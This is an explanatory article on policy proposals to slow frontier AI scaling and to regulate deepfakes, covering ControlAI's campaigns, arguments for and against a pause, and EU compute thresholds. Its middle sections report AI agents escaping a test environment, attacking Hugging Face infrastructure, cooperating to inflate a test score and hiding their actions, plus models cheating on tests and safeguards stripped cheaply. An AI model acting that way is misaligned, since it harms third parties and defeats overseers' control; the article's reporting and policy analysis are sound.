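# Policy proposals for limiting frontier AI scaling and regulating deepfakes

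## What is being regulated, and how the two causes came together

Frontier AI scaling is the practice of training the most capable AI models with more computing power, data and parameters to make them more capable still. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that looks or sounds like a real person. Proposals to limit scaling come mostly from people who fear that humans will lose control of very capable AI, while proposals on deepfakes come mostly from people worried about sexual abuse, fraud and political deception. The two causes have different critics and are mostly covered by separate statutes. They came together in late 2023 in the programme of ControlAI, a British campaign group, and their supporters make the same claim about whom the law should bind.

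### Models, compute and scaling

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model can power a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tutoring app. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, calls it a general-purpose AI model, which must show "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model as more capable ones are developed.

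An AI system combines a model with the other parts needed to make a product. In a chatbot, these include an interface, access controls and often a set of tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the distinction matters legally because different companies often handle the model and the system, and they differ in how well they can foresee and reduce a risk.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". A model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the network and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes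 six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With more compute, developers can train a bigger network on more data, and such a network can pick up more patterns. The relation is surprisingly regular. In experiments from 2020 that Sastry and colleagues cite, Jared Kaplan and his co-authors found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Small drops in error have come with large gains in what models can do, and developers have accordingly used more compute. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months from the early 2010s to 2024.

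The curve predicts average error, though, not particular abilities. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on language and which turned out to play chess well. The curve also implies diminishing returns, since each equal improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from this that the lead of very large models over modest ones will shrink, and that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capability scarce. Better algorithms also make capability less scarce by getting more out of each operation. Compute is therefore a usable but rough proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time.

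### Two definitions of a deepfake

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* page defines deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, "that a reasonable person would mistake as real". The AI Act's definition covers images, audio and video that AI has produced or altered. The content must resemble an "existing" person, object, place, entity or event, and be likely to mislead someone into thinking it is "authentic or truthful".

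The EU definition has no consent test. In its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates the staff. The video counts as a deepfake whether or not the executive agreed to it. ControlAI's definition excludes the video if the executive agreed. It also excludes faked buildings, products and events, which cannot consent. *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (Zolynski, 2026) calls the EU definition "very comprehensive" because it extends so far beyond people.

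The European Commission reads the definition of a deepfake even more broadly. The person shown need only be someone who could plausibly exist, which is hard to square with the word "existing" in the statute, and the maker need not intend to deceive anyone. Content can also qualify if it would deceive children or elderly people in its foreseeable audience, even if a reasonable or average person would not believe it.

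It is less clear when the Act covers ordinary photo editing. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) argues that the Act leaves too much open, and uses as a test case Google's "best take" feature, which combines faces from several shots of the same group. The later guidelines treat colour correction and cosmetic touch-ups as minor but list face replacement among the changes that require a machine-readable mark, so a "best take" photo could still fall into either category.

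The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. The EU definition triggers a duty to disclose, and a broad definition does less harm when it leads only to a label. ControlAI wants a ban, which would cover licensed digital actors and authorised voice clones if the definition had no consent test.

Both definitions depend on someone being fooled, which suits fraud and political fakes but not sexual images. Read literally, neither clearly covers a nude picture of a real woman with "AI-generated" printed across it, which deceives nobody but can still humiliate her.

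### The pause letter and ControlAI's three campaigns

The best-known early call to stop scaling is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the labs did not pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on sale. The letter already combined the two causes, since its signatories also wanted oversight of large pools of computing power and watermarks to help people tell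 real content from synthetic.

ControlAI started in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, was also affiliated with Conjecture, an AI company whose chief executive had signed the pause letter. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) called voluntary commitments by AI companies insufficient and proposed a global cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model.

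The group's first target was the responsible scaling policy, a company's own promise to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated capabilities. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes such policies as freedom to scale without limits, and credits the group with keeping them out of the summit's communiqué. The communiqué does not endorse them, but it does not call for restraint either. A passage quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Responsible scaling was still on the agenda at Bletchley. Days earlier the British government had published a guide to company safety practices that opened with "responsible capability scaling", and one of the summit's roundtables discussed how developers should scale responsibly. The public record does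 not show whether anyone had planned a formal endorsement that ControlAI could have stopped.

ControlAI also lists among its achievements a speech in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, recognised AI as a "major extinction risk", which overstates what he said. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak quoted a warning about extinction, but he called loss of control an extreme and unlikely case and told people not to lose sleep over it. The group was visible at the time, though. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another campaign group, reported on ControlAI's London campaigning and its YouGov poll, in which 60 per cent of respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

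The second campaign opposed a late push to exempt foundation models from the AI Act, which was then in its last weeks of negotiation. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that an exemption would have left the most powerful models unregulated, and left small firms liable for harms caused by models they had bought in and could not inspect or repair. ControlAI says it "defeated" the exemption. The outcome is easy to confirm, because the Act defines general-purpose models and the "systemic risk" that the strongest of them pose. ControlAI's part in it is harder to confirm, because the group was only two months old and many others opposed the exemption, including the European Parliament's negotiators. The page also says the Act was "fully passed" on 13 March 2024, but that was the date of the Parliament's vote, and the regulation is dated 13 June.

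From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned for a ban on deepfakes that would cover everyone involved in producing them, including model developers. By its own count, the campaign gained the public support of 64 British legislators, a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft bills for Britain and the United States, and a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". The coalition's makeup suggests that campaigning on deepfakes, which already had victims, gave a group worried about extinction allies who had no particular view on superintelligence. Arbel and colleagues recommend much the same strategy to anyone who wants AI regulated. They argue that rules against present harms lay the groundwork for rules against future ones, and that the broadest coalition takes both seriously. ControlAI has since turned to superintelligent AI, and now asks British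 voters to press their MPs for a law prohibiting its development.

### Binding the builders or regulating the uses

All three campaigns rest on the view that the law should bind the few companies that build the technology as well as the many people who misuse it. Lawyers call rules on chips, training and model developers "upstream", and rules on applications and users "downstream".

Arbel and colleagues, who are law professors, make the scholarly case for what they call "systemic regulation", which means regulating AI as a technology, starting in research and development. They argue that some risks are inherent in the technology wherever it runs, and that separate statutes for each harm would be slow to pass and would leave gaps, especially for harms nobody has foreseen. They add that developers cannot guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model as intended. They cite an experiment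 in which researchers at MIT took a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train and removed its safeguards for about $200. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. But the experiment does show that a developer's safeguards offer little protection once outsiders have a copy of the model, which is a reason to act before release. Arbel and colleagues also want targeted laws, for instance against AI fraud.

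The rival view is that law should regulate what people do with AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that "AI safety is not a model property", because whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that technical triggers are poorly targeted. A compute threshold can cover harmless climate modelling, and companies can redesign a product to escape the wording of a rule while keeping the risk. The paper cites as a precedent legislation on genetically modified crops that singled out one laboratory technique and so rewarded developers for finding another. The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026) applies the argument to deepfakes, urging lawmakers to look at the systems and people that use the tools. *Law Proofing the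 Future* (2026) goes further, arguing against passing a new statute for each new technology.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, describes upstream rules as blunter than downstream ones, because a chip maker cannot tell medical research from weapons work. Upstream rules fit harms that are recognisable without context, such as child sexual abuse material, and offenders whom no court can reach. Downstream rules fit harms that depend on context, such as a fake video of a politician that may be a lie or a joke.

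By that standard, the case for upstream regulation looks stronger for scaling than for deepfakes. If a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, its developer is the obvious party to regulate. But ControlAI's definition of a deepfake depends on consent, and a model developer usually cannot know whether the person in a picture agreed. An upstream rule would have to forbid some kinds of image outright or require someone to check for permission.

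### Where law can act

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the possible targets of AI law by actor, from chip designers to end users. Sorting them by the life cycle of a model gives a slightly different list: chips, training, internal use by the developer, release, applications, users and platforms.

Chips are the first target for regulation because they are physical and few firms make them. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines that chip factories use. Governments can count chips and withhold them, as the United States has done through export controls.

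A large training run is visible because it uses thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and because cloud companies already meter their customers' use. A law can require a developer to give notice of a run, obtain a licence for it, or keep it below a size limit.

Companies start using a model internally once it works, sometimes months before any customer sees it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the European AI Office. Rules that start at the point of sale can miss internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them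 on the market.

The developer alone decides who gets a model up to the moment of release. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can copy them, and no regulator can recall the copies. Arbel and colleagues note that Llama 2, a leading open model of 2023, was a file of about 140 gigabytes that anyone with an ordinary connection could download in little more than an hour.

Application makers know far better than the model's developer what their product is for, and a law can hold them responsible for that purpose. Their applications can also make a model more dangerous. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that when the system around a model makes it significantly more capable, the system's provider should share the testing and safeguards that developers now carry out.

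Criminal law and civil suits target users, who are most to blame because they choose to commit the fraud or make the deepfake. Both work when a court can identify the offender and has jurisdiction, but courts often can't identify anonymous offenders and often lack jurisdiction over foreign ones.

Platforms become involved once the content is spreading. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, requires them to remove non-consensual intimate images when notified, by which time the victim has usually had to find the image herself.

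## The arguments for and against slowing frontier AI

The case for limiting frontier AI is an argument about control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give one of the fullest versions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and by superintelligence they mean AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Reduced to premises, the argument runs:

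1. Developers cannot reliably give an AI model the goals they intend.
2. AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so capabilities may soon grow faster than anyone can study them.
3. If a sufficiently capable model pursued the wrong goals, people might get no chance to correct the mistake.
4. A company that waits until it can control its models loses ground to companies that don't wait.

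Therefore governments, or companies under some enforceable agreement, should limit how fast frontier models improve.

In this argument, competition is the reason for rules, since without it each company could choose to wait. The premise about AI building AI is mostly a reason to act soon, so someone who rejects it can still favour limits at a later date.

### Evidence for the premises

A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and the resulting network is mostly opaque, so nobody can set its goals directly. Scher and colleagues point out that, despite developers' efforts, users can already talk models out of their safeguards, and models already exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that in a study of cybersecurity tests, Britain's AI Security Institute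 caught every model it tried attempting to cheat at least some of the time. It also quotes Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), as saying that "no lab has a robust solution". This is good evidence that training is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model would try to take power from people, which is a prediction about models that do not exist yet.

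The best review of AI building AI comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The length of software task that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent over a similar period of five to seven days. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, estimates using a simple forecasting model that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have named 2028 for full automation.

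It is less clear whether any of this has made AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarks show a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP adds that even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, for instance if data ran short. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI.

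Scher and colleagues argue that a failure could be irreversible, although no one can offer direct evidence of this. They reason that humanity could probably survive AI-driven wars, unemployment or engineered diseases, but not a capable system that aimed to stop people from building rivals to it, or that pursued a goal to which human survival was irrelevant. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in models too capable for people to recover from a mistake. If they are right, developers cannot learn to solve these problems by trial and error, and success with weaker models is little evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

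The premise about competition fits how the companies behave. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned odds of about 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build. Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. Still, the premise is too strong if it means that no company can ever wait. Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A leading company can evidently wait for weeks, though none has offered to wait for years on its own.

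### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 did more than any other event to change positions. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that no employee had told the models to attack another company, and that no employee knew about the attack for several days. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate for six days. According to Platformer, they found that a large group of AI agents (models acting on their own over many steps) had cooperated to get a better test score and had tried to disguise their actions. A few of the agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

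One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that she thought the agents had come "more than 50%" of the way to taking over completely. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause "made little sense". He now argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and points out that Anthropic has had similar, less severe ones. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents that are as badly aligned but more capable could take over the entire internet. In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). By 12 September, the chief executives of both companies were calling for the whole field to slow down, as Huo reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

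Dozens of other companies, led by Nvidia, instead formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many had just signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Google added their names after it was first published, but Anthropic did not sign.

The incident is the best evidence so far that developers can lose control of the goals their most capable models pursue. It is weaker evidence about irreversibility, because it hurt nobody, did little economic damage and left records that outsiders could study. But the investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read thousands of pages of those records and could not rule out that it had misled them. Cotra's "more than 50%" is her own judgement of how close the agents came rather than a calculation.

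### What experts estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers, from October 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version, which also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, was answered by 1,321 people, with a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Even so, 68 per cent of the survey's respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

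These numbers may be unreliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* calls the survey speculative and possibly biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The answers themselves give more cause for doubt. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Expertise in building AI may not make the estimates much more reliable, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. But people who seek out those ideas are often worried already. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the talks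 was 50.5 per cent.

In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Advocates of limits could easily misuse this result, because AI in the slow scenario is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans. The fivefold difference therefore mainly reflects how dangerous the experts think very capable AI is. It does not show how much safer the world would be if AI reached the same capability a few years later, which is what a slowdown would achieve. Optimists and pessimists did agree in their written explanations that faster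 progress leaves less time to adapt, which bears more directly on the case for a slowdown.

Individual estimates vary even more. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at below 0.01 per cent. Estimates this far apart cannot all come from the same evidence, and averaging them into a single risk estimate would be a mistake.

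### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands signed in late 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports its development. The public could therefore keep the prohibition in place by withholding its support, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

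Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and did before the incident. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The polls differed in wording and answer options, but they do not suggest that the summer's events affected the public nearly as much as the industry.

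Polls that mention a trade-off find similar results. Gallup found that 80 per cent favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. In Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But slower development is easy to accept in the abstract, and neither poll asked people to give up anything specific, such as a particular medicine or a pay rise. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, found two-thirds of adults worried about significant harm to humanity, but its question specified AI developed "without proper safeguards", wording that encourages worry.

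### Objections and replies

Many sceptics think the danger is imaginary. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Scher and colleagues reply that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. But this comparison assumes the danger is real, which LeCun denies. Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from components and operating records, whereas the 10 per cent comes from opinion surveys. IFP makes a better argument for choosing measures that have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small, such as making companies report what their research systems can do. That argument supports preparing to slow AI, but isn't enough to justify slowing it now.

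Delaying AI would also harm people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei accepts that premise. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose that advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century. A year's delay would lose one year of benefits and a catastrophe would lose all hundred, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Counting only the next 40 years, roughly what a middle-aged person has left, raises the threshold to 2.5 points. Counting the lives that a catastrophe would end lowers it. No delay could meet the one-point threshold for someone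 who shares LeCun's estimate of the risk, while someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would need a year's delay to remove at least a tenth of it.

IFP argues that the choice is less stark, because companies could move computing power from risky internal research to spreading the AI they already have. This would preserve some of the benefits, but not the cures that only a more capable model could find.

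Another objection, which Amodei himself used to make, is that it is unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to deceive or scheme coherently, and studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models do misbehave in these ways, he thinks researchers could use "an extra year or two" to reduce the risk greatly. IFP would also use the time to build defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which would be useful even if alignment research made no progress. Amodei argues persuasively that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, but he gives no evidence that a year or two would be enough.

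A delay may also set back dangerous capabilities by much less than its stated length. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that in his group's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

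Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Investors repeated the charge after the incident. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, dismisses their complaint as predictable. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that the real danger is concentrating AI in a few companies. Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, also asks whether safety is the companies' only motive.

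The companies could be self-interested and still be right about the risk, but their self-interest is a good reason to look at who gains from each rule. If every developer slows down equally, whoever leads today keeps the lead. A ban on open-weight models would remove the cheapest competition. Limits that bind only the largest developers would constrain the incumbents and could address part of Zuckerberg's worry. IFP warns that a company that automates its research in private might pull far ahead of everyone else, so limits on that research would also limit the concentration of power.

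### The China objection

Officials in Washington most often object that a slowdown would give China the lead. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". President Trump has opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Anthropic partly agrees. It argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules, and that they now have a substantial lead in computing power, which US export controls protect.

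The objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues, who want AI development halted, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If China also paused but nobody enforced the agreement on other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A US slowdown shorter than the American lead would shrink that lead without putting China ahead. If both countries could verify a slowdown, neither would necessarily lose its position. Most serious proposals for a long delay therefore include China and depend on verification.

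The case for racing also depends on whether developers can control superintelligence. If they can, finishing second to an authoritarian state could be a disaster, but if they can't, the winner would be the first to lose control and would gain nothing by getting there sooner. People who fear China and people who fear AI often disagree about whether control is possible without saying so.

### Pace, pause or halt

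Supporters of slowing frontier AI disagree about how far to go. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He wants progress to continue more slowly, with external inspectors working inside the companies and a waiting period before new models help to build their successors. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Altman would instead limit how far AI may surpass people, and loosen the limit as safety measures improve.

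The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to reach an international deal. Lifland and his colleagues would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, under a treaty led by the United States and China, for as long as alignment takes, "potentially decades". People could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up America's technological lead and open some routes to authoritarian abuse, though they think it would open fewer than the present course. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

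Much of the disagreement is about how long developers need to learn to control superintelligence, and how long the United States can slow down before China overtakes it. If the first period is shorter than the second, the United States can slow down for long enough without China's cooperation. Lifland thinks that "many years" of slowdown are necessary and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would be enough, but admits that Amodei never quite says so, and Amodei's plan includes coordination with China. Amodei hopes for a year or two of extra time without losing the American lead. If MIRI's estimate of a six-month lead is about right, he can get this only if China also slows down or export controls make the lead much longer.

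Analysts can estimate the lead by comparing the two countries' models, although secret models may make the estimate inaccurate. No accepted test would show whether alignment is one year away or thirty. The companies hope that AI will speed up safety research, but Lifland calls their plans "nebulous". Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so evidence could settle at least part of his dispute with the people who want a pause.

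MIRI and the AI Futures Project both expect alignment to take a long time, but they disagree about what to do if China refuses a deal. MIRI's position is based on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If that is true, it makes no difference which country builds it first, and resuming the race slowly is not an acceptable fallback. The AI Futures Project would still accept the risk of resuming slowly rather than let China win.

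## Laws that apply above a compute threshold

The laws passed so far do much less than any of these plans would. The EU, California and New York require developers of very large models to assess dangers, publish or file documents, and report serious incidents. All three laws use training compute to decide which developers must comply. A company that meets these requirements can train as large a model as it likes, whereas the treaties some campaigners want would forbid training above a ceiling.

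### How developers estimate training compute

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is parameters and D is training tokens. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. To make a prediction, the network does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Two examples:

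- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 400 billion parameters and the same data: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lowest relevant threshold. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The AI Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two American laws start at 10²⁶. The smaller model in the example is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk threshold. The larger one is at 3.6 times that threshold but still outside both American laws. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

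Developers can instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days and 10²⁶ in about eight months.

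The Commission wants developers to count nearly all the compute that adds to a model's abilities before release, including compute used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Its estimate can be off by up to 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10²⁵.

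### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The EU nearly had no binding rules for these models. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by its uses. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy made a late push to exempt them, circulating a joint paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and limitations, and at first nobody would face sanctions for breaking a code. The three governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI and that the Act should not regulate the technology itself.

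European developers made much the same case. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to catch up with far richer American companies, which could more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the Act to remain a product-safety law that put the duties on whoever turned a model into a product. Mistral also had good access to the French government through its adviser Cédric O, a former digital minister.

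Civil-society groups objected that a code without sanctions would leave developers to judge their own work. ControlAI described foundation models as having capabilities "which their developers cannot predict". If so, a small firm that builds an application on someone else's model is even less likely to predict them. This was awkward for the three governments because far more European companies buy models than train them, so an exemption would have protected a few developers and harmed their customers.

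Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Developers of all general-purpose models have some documentation and copyright duties, but only developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce danger. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. The codes remained as a way to show compliance with binding rules backed by fines. France and Germany kept pressing after the deal, and *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that both wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

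### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

All providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The rules apply regardless of a provider's revenue. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these providers must address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

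A developer should estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is over 10²⁵ FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, which can therefore learn of a model months before it is finished. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of what the law requires. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

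These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. That power is the closest the Act comes to limiting scaling, but it applies to sales in Europe, so a developer can keep training elsewhere.

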